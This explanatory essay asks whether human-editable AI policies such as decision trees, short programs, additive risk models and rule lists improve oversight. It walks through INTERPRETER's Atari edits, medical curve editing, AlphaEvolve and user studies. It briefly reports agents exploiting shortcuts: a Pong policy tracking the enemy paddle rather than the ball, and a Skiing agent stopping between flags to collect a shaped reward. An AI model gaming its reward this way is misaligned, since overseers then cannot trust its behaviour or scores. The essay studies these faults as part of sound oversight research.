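# Human-Editable AI Policies: Do They Improve Oversight or Add New Errors?

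## What is a human-editable AI policy?

A human-editable AI policy is a rule for choosing actions that a person can read and change directly. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from trial and reward. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which an agent observes the current state of its environment at each step, its policy π returns an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A policy is therefore a function from states to actions, π: S → A, and it can be stored in different ways. Most learned policies are neural networks, which store the function as thousands or billions of numbers. An overseer, the person or team responsible for noticing and correcting bad behavior, can rarely trace a mistake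 to particular numbers. An editable policy stores the function in parts that a person can identify, such as the branches of a decision tree or the lines of a program.

Advocates argue that this lets an overseer fix a fault at its source. But research on spreadsheets, programming by non-professionals, and software maintenance has found that people who change rules often introduce new faults, and editing an AI policy is the same kind of work.

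Take a thermostat for a small office. Its policy reads the temperature in degrees Celsius, whether anyone is in the building, and the hour of the day:

```
def thermostat(temp, occupied, hour):
    if occupied and temp < 20: return "heat"
    if occupied and temp > 25: return "cool"
    if temp < 8: return "heat"
    return "off"
```

The program runs from top to bottom and stops at the first condition that holds. With nobody in the building it heats only below eight degrees, to keep the pipes from freezing, so on winter mornings the staff arrive at eight o'clock to a cold office. The overseer replaces the second line with this one:

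```
    if hour >= 6 and temp < 20: return "heat"
```

An edit is a direct change that a person makes to the policy itself. For example, an overseer changes one line, using no training data, so that the heating starts at six and the building is warm when staff arrive. The edit also has side effects that the overseer has not noticed yet.

### The editable forms

Each branching point in a decision tree compares a measurement with a threshold, and each leaf specifies an action. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) built such trees to control a building's heating and cooling. They started with a learned model of how the building warms and cools, and an optimizer that searched for good temperature settings by random sampling. The optimizer could return quite different settings under identical conditions, so they ran it repeatedly on each input, kept the most frequent setting,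 and fitted a tree to the results. The Pittsburgh tree had 599 leaves and the Tucson tree had 1,646.

An edit to a tree can move a threshold, add a branch or replace the action in a leaf. An and colleagues used an algorithm, rather than a person, to replace actions. It traced the path to every leaf to check that, when a room is too cold, the target temperature is higher than the current one. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves failed this check, and the algorithm replaced their targets with the median of the comfort range. The Pittsburgh tree needed no such changes.

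Programs can express everything a decision tree can, as well as arithmetic. Early methods used a trained network to guide a search through programs in a policy language (*From Language Models to Control Policies*, 2026), which was specific to each environment (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Language models now do much of the writing. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), Guo, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write and repeatedly revise programs for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and kept the candidates that scored best. Their best program is 59 lines long. It fires the main engine when the craft is high above the pad and falling faster than 1.0 in the simulator's units. An engineer who wants a gentler descent can change the 1.0 to 0.8 without retraining anything. The program landed successfully 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a neural network trained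 with a standard algorithm, but the program's average reward was a third lower. Guo and colleagues scored each candidate on ten episodes. If they also used ten episodes to measure the success rates, the program landed successfully only one more time than the network.

Some lines of code are harder to edit than a single number such as a speed limit. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on programs that schedule jobs, gives a rule that favors the largest remaining workload whenever 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST is above zero. AO stands for the operations available and ST for how much their durations vary. A reader can see which way each measurement pushes the choice, but it is much less clear how changing −1.84 to −1.50 would affect the schedule. The paper leaves studies with human readers to future work.

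A rule list is an ordered set of conditions, each paired with an action. The policy takes the action for the first condition that is met. The thermostat is an example. An editor can rewrite, add, delete or move rules. Moving a rule can change the policy's behavior because earlier rules take priority over later ones. People often write these rules by hand, but algorithms can also extract them from a neural network, as SCoBots does for Atari games.

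Additive models need a little more explaining. A generalized additive model computes a score by adding up a separate curve for each input:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

An algorithm learns curves relating inputs to a prediction directly from data, without imitating a network, and a person edits the model by redrawing a curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this and describes a physician using it on a model of sepsis risk in children. The physician knew of no physiological reason for a peak near 96°F in the temperature curve and replaced it with a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F. Another example is a pneumonia model that had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death, probably because asthmatic patients had received care sooner. The pattern was true of the training data but would have been dangerous as a guide to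 hospital admission. A risk score becomes a policy when a hospital attaches an action to it, such as treating everyone above a cutoff. Redrawing a curve then changes who gets treated.

The last form is instructions to a language model in ordinary prose, such as the system prompt that a company places before every conversation. People usually write these instructions, and they edit the policy by changing the sentences. But the text is only part of the policy, because its effect on behavior depends on the model's weights, which editing the text doesn't change.

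### The running policy and the readable copy

Trees and programs are often made by distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a neural network. In the version that Kohler and colleagues found to work well, the network acts first, and the algorithm fits a small model to the states the network visited and the actions it took. The small model then acts, and the algorithm labels each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there, adds these examples to the data, and fits the model again. The later rounds matter because a slightly wrong imitation soon drifts into states that the network never visited. Kohler and colleagues produced roughly 40,000 smaller policies with this and related methods. These policies almost always matched the original network on simple control tasks, but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games.

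Faithfulness is how often the readable model gives the same output as the network it stands for. A tree with 95% faithfulness differs from its network in one situation out of twenty, but that figure holds only for the mix of situations used to measure it. The situations where they differ may include the rare cases that an overseer most wants to get right.

Editing a distilled policy changes the agent's behavior only if the distilled policy is the one running. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distills an agent's policy into a tree that serves as a "surrogate" for explaining the agent's behavior. Correcting a leaf of that tree would improve the tree but leave the agent unchanged. An and colleagues, by contrast, used the tree itself to control their simulated building. INTERPRETER, the method Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues present in *Interpretable and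 Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), likewise runs the extracted program in place of the network. In both cases, an edit takes effect at the next decision, but the overseer is running an imitation that lacks whatever the distillation lost.

A third possibility is to edit the network based on a readable explanation. Wang and colleagues are wary of this because people can change only a small part of the behavior that way, and their changes are likely to have unknown effects.

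Ringer and Tokio (2026) observe in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that programs extracted to replace a network often remain too large for people to understand reliably. For example, anyone can follow a single decision down the Tucson tree, but few people would read all 1,646 of its endings.

### Retraining, overriding and switching off

Besides editing the policy, an overseer can retrain, override or switch off a misbehaving system. Retraining changes the policy through its data or reward, and the training algorithm determines which parts change. Overriding replaces only one output. If the first employee to arrive presses a button for heat, the office is cold again the next morning. Switching the system off stops every output, good and bad, including the thermostat's frost protection.

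European law focuses on people's ability to override or stop an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The article also includes a general power to intervene in the system's operation, but it does not list changing the system's rules. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Under the same guidance, a substantial modification to a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Rewriting a system's policy might count as a substantial modification,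 though pressing an override button hardly would.

Research on how people interact with AI has a similar gap. In *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) reviewed that literature and found that most of it covers only explaining a system's decisions or, occasionally, letting people contest them. Only a handful of studies let people modify how the AI works.

### Four steps that can each fail

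The claim that editability improves oversight depends on an overseer completing four steps.

1. The overseer notices the fault. Ten cold employees will complain, but a fault that troubles nobody in a position to complain can run for years.
2. The overseer finds its cause in the text. Cold mornings might suggest that the threshold of 20 degrees is too low. Raising it to 22 does nothing before eight o'clock, because the same line also requires somebody to be in the building.
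3. The overseer writes a change that removes the fault. Starting the heating at seven would fix the mild mornings and leave the coldest ones, when the building needs two hours to warm up.
4. The change breaks nothing else. The thermostat edit fails here. It dropped the occupancy test, so a guard who works from midnight to six at weekends loses the heating that the old line provided, and the boiler now runs all Sunday in an empty building.

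An overseer who has a 90% chance of getting each step right, given success at the earlier steps, completes all four about 66% of the time. Missing a fault leaves the system as it was, but a careless change, or one based on a wrong diagnosis, can make it worse.

Software engineers have names for what can go wrong in the last two steps. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (2010), Gu, Barr and colleagues define a fix's coverage as the extent to which it handles all the inputs that trigger the bug, and its disruption as the deviations from intended behavior that it introduces. They trace one bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, through three fixes in three months. The first left out one mode of operation, and the programmer admitted in a comment to having "no idea" what to do about it. The second handled that mode but failed the project's regression tests, which check that old features still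 work, and the third passed them.

A regression is behavior that was right before a change and is wrong after it. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such case a "negative flip" and note that flips occur even when an update raises average accuracy. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) shows why the average hides them with a toy example in which two updates produce the same net change, but one breaks one case in ten while the other breaks three and fixes enough additional cases to make up the difference. Both papers study updates to learned models, but the definition applies equally to a policy line that a person edits by hand.

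### What counts as safer

Gu and colleagues rank one fix above another when it covers at least as much and disrupts no more. That leaves many pairs of fixes unranked, and it cannot settle whether to accept an edit that cures one fault and causes another. For that an overseer needs a measure of harm. The AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the same idea works for a policy:

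H(π) = Σₛ p_π(s) · h(s, π(s))

Here h is the harm done by the policy's action in situation s, and p_π(s) is how often s arises under the policy. An edit makes a system safer if it lowers the total H, whether or not it fixes the fault the overseer had in mind. The frequencies depend on the policy because actions change what happens next, which is one reason a correction that looks sound may not lower H. An and colleagues concede that their 88 new settings guarantee heating in the right direction but don't account for the risk of overshooting. They compared the finished tree with other controllers but not with the uncorrected tree, so the effect of the 88 changes on total comfort is unknown.

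Suppose that ten office employees each used to spend one cold hour on five mornings a week, and that the guard now spends four cold hours on each of two nights. The edit removes fifty person-hours of cold a week and adds eight. This makes the building safer unless the guard's cold hours are more than about six times as bad as the employees'. The overseer could have kept the guard warm too by writing `(occupied or hour >= 6)`, but the system would still heat the empty building on Sundays.

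## What can an overseer do with an editable policy?

An editable policy is most useful when the measure used to train it is wrong. A learning algorithm improves a policy by whatever measure people give it, such as a game's score or the outcomes in hospital records. If that measure is wrong, more training strengthens the bad behavior, and somebody has to supply knowledge that the data lack. An overseer can write that knowledge into one rule of an editable policy and leave the other rules unchanged.

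Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to distill trained networks into short Python programs. They corrected two game-playing programs by changing one line in each, and improved a third by joining two programs.

### How INTERPRETER writes a program

INTERPRETER starts with a trained network and a list of measurements that describe each situation. In an Atari game, these are mostly objects' positions on the screen, which a separate tool reads from the game's memory. The method first drops measurements that never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle.

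Next comes imitation, using the loop in which the network labels the states that its imitator reaches. This loop is called Dagger, and Kohler and colleagues ran it for ten rounds of 10,000 steps, fitting a new tree each time. A variant called Q-Dagger gives some states more weight than others:

w(s) = meanₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Suppose the ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong, and the three possible moves have Q-values of 6, 3 and 0. The state's weight is the mean minus the minimum, which is 3. When the ball is flying away and every move has a Q-value of 5, the weight is 0 and the tree can choose any move. The weighting should reserve a small tree's branches for states where the choice of move affects the reward, but it made no clear difference in the INTERPRETER experiments.

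INTERPRETER's trees can test the difference between two measurements as well as single measurements. For example, Player.y − Ball.y gives the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball. On the Atari games, trees without these tests could not get close to the network's performance, however many branches they had. The drawback is that there can be too many differences to consider. Seaquest's 172 measurements form 14,706 pairs. The first step cuts the measurements to 54, which form 1,431 pairs. When Kohler and colleagues skipped that step, the computer ran out of memory on games with many objects.

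A cap on the number of leaves keeps the tree short. A tree with 16 leaves has 31 nodes, counting both leaves and branching points. The algorithm keeps the best of its ten trees, writes each branching point as an if-else statement, and merges redundant branches. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but the algorithm's programs failed to control two simulated legged robots, Hopper and Walker2d.

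### Three edits

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine. The manual tells players to rescue as many divers as they can, but the game rewards the agent for killing enemies and gives it nothing for saving divers. The network therefore learned to fight, and the program that imitates it did the same. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of a 32-node program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
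```

The submarine saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. Further training on the same score would not have rewarded the agent for changing.

This result doesn't measure the edit's side effects. Because the new line comes first, it overrides every rule below it whenever its condition holds, and most of those rules make the submarine shoot at enemies. While the submarine is heading straight up, it can't shoot a shark or steer around it. The measure also counts one rescued diver as a success, although the goal in the manual is to rescue as many as possible. The appendix prints the full edited program, but the paper doesn't report a score for the whole game after the edit. That score would be imperfect because it rewards fighting, but it would help show whether the submarine now does worse at everything else.

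The Pong program had a different fault. One of its six tests used the height of the enemy's paddle:

```
if Enemy.y <= 0.25: return "LEFT"
else: return "RIGHT"
```

LEFT and RIGHT move the player's paddle down and up. The enemy normally follows the ball so closely that its height is a good substitute for the ball's, but this fails if the enemy behaves differently. Kohler and colleagues replaced Enemy.y with Ball.y. The edited program played the normal game as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped in a variant called LazyEnemy, where the enemy stands still after returning the ball. The enemy's position now appears nowhere in the program, so a reader can be certain that it doesn't affect the paddle. This would be much harder to establish for a neural network by testing it.

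In Tennis, no program of up to 64 nodes could match the network. Players change ends, and the network appeared to use one strategy above the net and another below it. Kohler and colleagues distilled a separate 32-node program for each end and wrote a test that chooses between them. The combined program beat a single 64-node program, so the improvement came from dividing the problem, not from extra length. This is more than an edit in the strict sense, because the algorithm had to produce two new programs, but it shows that a person can contribute structure the algorithm failed to find.

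### Finding the Pong shortcut

The fault in Pong was discovered through an earlier system called SCoBots, introduced in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). SCoBots agents convert the screen into named objects and compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm then distills the network into a decision tree.

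When the researchers followed the tree's decisions in Pong, they saw that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then found that the enemy paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the enemy paddle's height and the ball's was 99.6%.

Ordinary neural agents had the same weakness. When Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible, both the neural agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. Neither high scores in the normal game nor importance maps had revealed the problem. The maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's decision, marked the player, the ball and the enemy, which looked sensible. The tree showed how the agent was using those objects. This is good evidence that a readable policy can help people notice a fault, although the researchers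 needed tests in altered games to confirm what the tree suggested.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by removing the enemy from the list of objects and retraining, which took 5 hours and 42 minutes. The new agent could play whether or not the enemy was visible. The INTERPRETER edit instead changed one word in a finished program. Both fixes completely remove the enemy's influence, but retraining also lets the rest of the policy adapt. The edit kept a threshold of 0.25 that the algorithm had chosen for the enemy's height, which worked because the two heights are almost interchangeable. If they had been less alike, the old threshold might not have suited the new measurement.

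Retraining can also go wrong in ways that a direct edit avoids. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between them, and the researchers had to add another reward for speed. Someone who edits a rule chooses the action directly, without guessing what behavior a reward will produce.

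But an overseer can only write rules about the policy's inputs. Kohler and colleagues point out that a Seaquest agent can't learn to respond to its oxygen level if that level isn't among its inputs, and a person couldn't write a rule about it either. Some existing rules are also hard to understand. For example, one test in the Seaquest program subtracts an enemy submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position.

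### Who made the edits?

Kohler and colleagues made all three edits themselves. They knew how INTERPRETER works and what its measurements mean, and they already knew about the Pong shortcut from the SCoBots research. The experiments therefore show that a short, effective correction can exist, but they provide little evidence of how often an overseer who starts with only the program and a complaint would find one.

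The INTERPRETER user study doesn't show what an overseer can do with an editable policy. In it, 19 machine learning practitioners saw Pong policies from four methods and rated each from 0 to 10 on how well they could explain it, follow it, trust it and correct it. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings on all four measures. However, the participants didn't correct any policies, and the questionnaire included the instruction, "You do not have to carefully read them."

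The program they rated highest for trust still contained the test on the enemy's height. The other policies used the enemy's position too, so INTERPRETER's ranking may have been justified. But the ratings don't show whether anyone spotted the fault or could have fixed it. Other researchers have asked participants to edit learned models and policies themselves.

### Correcting a medical model

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective has the same kind of fault as the Pong program, but the stakes are much higher. Retraining the model on the same records would reproduce the pattern, because the asthmatic patients in them had probably received care sooner. Testing it on other patients from the same hospitals wouldn't expose the problem, since those with asthma would do better there too. An overseer has to know something about how hospitals treat people with asthma to see the danger.

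GAM Changer, Wang and colleagues' curve-editing tool, lets doctors correct such models without writing code. They can select part of a curve and flatten it, drag it, replace it with a straight line or make it rise steadily. Wang and colleagues used the tool on a pneumonia model trained on data from 14,199 patients. They deleted the effect of asthma, so the model treats asthmatic patients as having average risk. Because the model adds its curves together, this edit leaves the other curves unchanged. Wang and colleagues call the change conservative, since asthma may increase the risk, and they want further experiments before adjusting it again.

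They also edited the curve for age. The predicted risk fell sharply after 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. This might reflect the unusual health of people who live that long, or just the small number of them in the data. The physicians worried that using the model would deny care to people who needed it, so the team raised the risk to match that of slightly younger patients. The tool showed that the edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and created two false alarms among the 28 affected patients in its sample. The affected patients were disproportionately women.

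Someone has to decide whether such a tradeoff is worthwhile, because the training data don't show which kind of mistake is worse. In the data for the team's sepsis model, for example, only 19 of 5,000 children had blood pressure more than 20 points below the normal level for their age, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the predicted risk for very low readings anyway, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than raising a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so a physician might edit a similar curve in the opposite direction.

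The research team made these edits too. A physician edited the sepsis model, and a machine learning researcher edited the pneumonia model in discussion with a physician. The edited sepsis model was not yet in use at a large hospital when the paper appeared, so the results concern predictions, not patients' health.

Wang and colleagues also had seven outside data scientists try the tool on a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. The model gave a lower score to applicants with very little debt. Five participants thought this made sense, perhaps because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. The tool made editing easy but couldn't settle whether the pattern needed correcting. One participant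 also worried that whoever controls the model "can just add whatever relationship they want."

### Readable code in Google's data centers

Google uses a readable policy on a much larger scale. Its AlphaEvolve system starts with an existing program and uses language models to write many altered versions. The system scores each version with a function the user supplies and repeats the process until it converges on an improved program (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026).

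One of the resulting programs helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. VentureBeat reports that the program targets "stranded resources," such as idle processors on a machine that has run out of memory. AlphaEvolve evaluated the program in a simulator based on past workloads. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that the program had been in use for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

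Google DeepMind says that human-readable code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If the scheduler makes a strange choice, an engineer can trace it to a particular line and submit a correction through the company's usual code review. These are sensible reasons to prefer readable code, but we can't tell from them how often engineers have corrected this program or whether their corrections worked.

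Google also runs a policy component that people can't read in this way. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a learned model that engineers built into Borg. They tested it and rolled it out with the same process as any other change to the scheduler's code, so careful deployment doesn't require readable rules. But if the model makes a bad choice, an engineer can't correct it by editing a line.

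AlphaEvolve is now available to any Google Cloud customer, according to InfoQ. More organizations will therefore have to maintain code that none of their employees wrote.

### Returning edited rules to a network

An overseer can sometimes have both readable rules and a neural network. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) trained networks whose units behave like the logical operations AND and OR. After training, an algorithm removes unnecessary connections and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. For policies that always choose the same action in the same state, each unit then corresponds to a logical rule. A person can edit the rules and convert them back into a network, which runs much faster than the rules.

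Baugh and colleagues tried this on a simple task in which an agent opens three doors and walks to a goal at the end of a corridor. They then changed the ending. In one version, the agent had to stop in front of the goal and use its door-opening action on it. In the other, it had to stand on the goal and use the same action. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both. For each version, the researchers changed one rule and added another, and the edited networks completed the tasks in the fewest possible steps without retraining. One of the new rules was:

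```
action(toggle) :- a_1, not a_3, a_12.
```

This rule tells the agent to use the door-opening action when conditions a_1 and a_12 hold and a_3 does not. The network formed these conditions during training, so an editor has to work out what they mean before writing such a rule. For example, a_3 meant that a closed door was one step ahead.

Converting a network into rules can also damage the policy before anyone edits it. In one run, three conditions had influenced an action to different degrees. Rounding made their influence equal, and the policy selected two actions at once. In Blackjack, the conversion reduced the win rate from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi simulation, the converted policies on average failed to finish from 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions.

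AI systems can make the edits too. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), one AI agent repeatedly edits the instructions and code that surround another agent's language model. For each edit, it records the evidence of a failure, the likely cause, what the edit should fix and what it might break. The next round of testing either confirms the edit or leads to its reversal. The editing agent can't alter the tests or switch to a different language model. People can use these records to check the reasoning behind each change, but they are then reviewing another system's edits rather than correcting the policy themselves.

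## Can people tell from reading a policy what it will do?

Before people can correct a policy, or review a correction that another system proposes, they have to work out what the text makes the agent do. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well a person can predict a model's output for a given input by following its rules. The edited thermostat does very well on this measure. Anyone who spends half a minute with the program can correctly say that the heating stays off at three o'clock on a Sunday morning when the building is at 15 degrees and a guard is inside. The overseer missed the problem because nobody asked what the program would do in that situation.

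An overseer therefore needs to trace individual cases and to think of cases where the policy goes wrong. Experiments suggest that people find the second task hard, even when the rules are short.

### Judging rules for capture-the-flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true of a system and when. Engineers use it to specify how robots should behave, and some algorithms learn such rules from data. Its main operators, "always" and "eventually", each apply to a stretch of time.

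Suppose a robot starts at column 1, row 8 of a grid. It has 30 steps to reach a goal at column 9, row 5, and it loses if it comes within one square of an enemy who stands still at column 5, row 5. An engineer gives it this rule:

*Always, from time 0 to time 10, the robot is in row 7 or higher; and eventually, from time 0 to time 30, the robot is at column 9, row 5.*

In symbols, with G for "always" and F for "eventually", the rule is G[0,10](y ≥ 7) ∧ F[0,30](x = 9 ∧ y = 5). It lets the robot wait at the start for ten steps, drop to row 5 and head for the goal straight through the enemy, even though it seems to send the robot along the top of the grid, past the enemy and down to the goal. A temporal rule limits the paths that a planning program may choose, whereas a decision tree picks one action in each situation. A temporal rule is valid only if every path it permits wins the game.

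In Siu and colleagues' version, the blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding stationary red players. Most of the 62 participants came from the general public, but some came from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 rules, answering that a rule was valid, that no path could satisfy it, or that it allowed a path on which blue loses.

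On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants approved rules more often than not, whether the rules were valid or let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. For an overseer, a mistaken approval is worse than a needless rejection, because it puts an unsafe rule into use, while a needless rejection wastes some time.

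Participants more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People with less experience were slightly more confident when they were right. An expert's confidence would therefore give a team almost no help in deciding which rules to check again.

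Each participant saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. The length of the rule and how deeply its conditions were nested also made no significant difference, though all of the rules were fairly short.

Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described rules written in temporal logic as interpretable or made a similar claim. None had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

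### Three good examples prove little

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten rules in a simpler game, where the robot had 30 steps to reach a goal without going near an enemy. The rules used the words "always" and "eventually" in place of symbols. Participants answered either "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

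One group judged the rules without drawing anything. The others first had to draw paths on the grid. They needed three paths that obeyed a rule and won to call it valid, or one path that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that each path obeyed the rule.

The people who only read the rules got 62% right. Those who drew paths got 66% without the software's feedback and 67% with it. These differences were not significant, although drawing paths took about twice as long (36 and 40 minutes on average, compared with 20). Overall accuracy was 65%, or 15 points above chance, which is only slightly better than in the first experiment, where 45% was 12 points above chance. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who had given up, and their groups were so small that a modest benefit could have gone undetected. They found no significant approval bias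 or effect of expertise this time, but only seven participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

The drawings help explain what went wrong. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey, so some people had misread it. But when a rule was invalid, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than the people who correctly rejected it were. They had understood what the rule allowed but concluded from three winning paths that the robot would always win, which examples of winning paths can't prove.

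One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for exceptions like this, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than experts in logic.

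Some evidence also suggests that people can judge single cases in temporal logic fairly well. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers decided whether a sequence of events satisfied a rule. Those participants were more accurate, although they also had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) asks people to judge cases instead of reading formulas. A person labels example runs as good or bad and answers questions in plain language, and software works out the formula. The method has not yet been tested in a study with human users.

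### Seeing how a model works can hide its mistakes

An overseer may also watch a policy's outputs one at a time and step in when one looks wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether knowing how a model works helps people do this. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a simple model.

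The model multiplied each measurement by a fixed weight and added up the results. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model that used two measurements, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one that used eight. Half of each group saw the weights, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, and the other half saw only the predictions. Another group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were almost always the same, so any difference in people's answers came from how the model was presented.

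People who saw the weights of the two-measurement model were the best at predicting its output. The last apartment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it counts every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. But people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country.

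In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model, and the harm from seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual layout. Participants who saw the weights again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but there was no significant difference among those who had read the warning.

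Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The order of the questions may also have contributed in the first two experiments, because participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who understood the model had just written down its inflated price, while people who couldn't see the weights often assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they started from a lower number.

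These experiments tested only one kind of model on members of the public, who were correcting prices, not looking for faults in the model. The researchers did look for faults, and the visible weights helped them. They could see the $350,000 weight on bathrooms, so they knew the model would misprice an apartment with too many of them. They say such a case would have been harder to find with a model they couldn't read. An overseer might therefore do better to read the policy for faults as a separate job, and keep the rules out of sight while checking individual outputs.

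### How much performance does a readable policy cost?

The rules in these experiments were short enough to fit on a screen, but many policies that perform well are far longer. In *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Polenciuc (2025) measured the tradeoff between size and performance by training decision trees of different sizes on recordings of three simulated robots. The scores below are averages over nine sets of recordings, on a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores for each task.

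| Policy | Limit on size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 3 levels or 8 leaves | 8.0 |
| Medium tree | 5 levels or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| Large tree | 20 levels and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| Unbounded tree | 30 levels, any number of leaves | 63.6 |
| 1,000 trees combined | 6 levels each | 76.8 |

Polenciuc thinks a person can check the small and medium trees, but there is little point in checking them on these tasks because they barely control the robot.

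Replacing a network with a tree loses much less performance on easier tasks. Ringer and Tokic distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. On the walking robot Walker2d, the tree scored less than half as much as the network. But on a swimming robot both scored 355, and on one version of LunarLander the tree scored 233 and its network 149. In the cart-and-pole balancing task, a tree with six leaves was enough.

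An algorithm can sometimes shrink a tree after training. Ringer and Tokic's method counts how often the policy visits each branch, removes the least visited ones, and runs the policy again to check that its reward hasn't fallen too far. On a version of LunarLander with continuous engine controls, the method cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the policy's average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4.

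This kind of pruning can make a program less safe. If the algorithm tested the office thermostat during a mild month, the line that protects the pipes from freezing would never run, and deleting it would not lower the test score. The shorter program would be easier to read, but it would let the pipes freeze and burst in January.

Another option is to split a policy into parts. Polenciuc trained a separate tree for each of the robot's joints, and when each tree had the same size limit as the large tree, the average score rose from 29.3 to 38.1. But the reader must then understand up to six trees and how they work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) suggests this may be difficult. Its 20 participants answered questions about how several agents coordinate, and they did better with a summary of the agents' joint behavior than with a separate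 graph of each agent's policy.

Even a person who had read every branch of Polenciuc's biggest trees might have struggled to predict what they do. One input is a target for the total reward the robot should try to earn. One tree for a hopping robot scored 113.5 with the target at 0.90, but only 58.6 when Polenciuc lowered the target to 0.85.

### Why computer time can't stand in for a reader

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often estimate readability from the policy itself. Ringer and Tokic count the leaves of a decision tree. Kohler and colleagues (2025) measured how long a computer takes to choose an action and how much memory the policy occupies, and they argue that these measures are adequate substitutes for simulatability. Trees are more readable than small neural networks by one of these two measures but less readable by the other.

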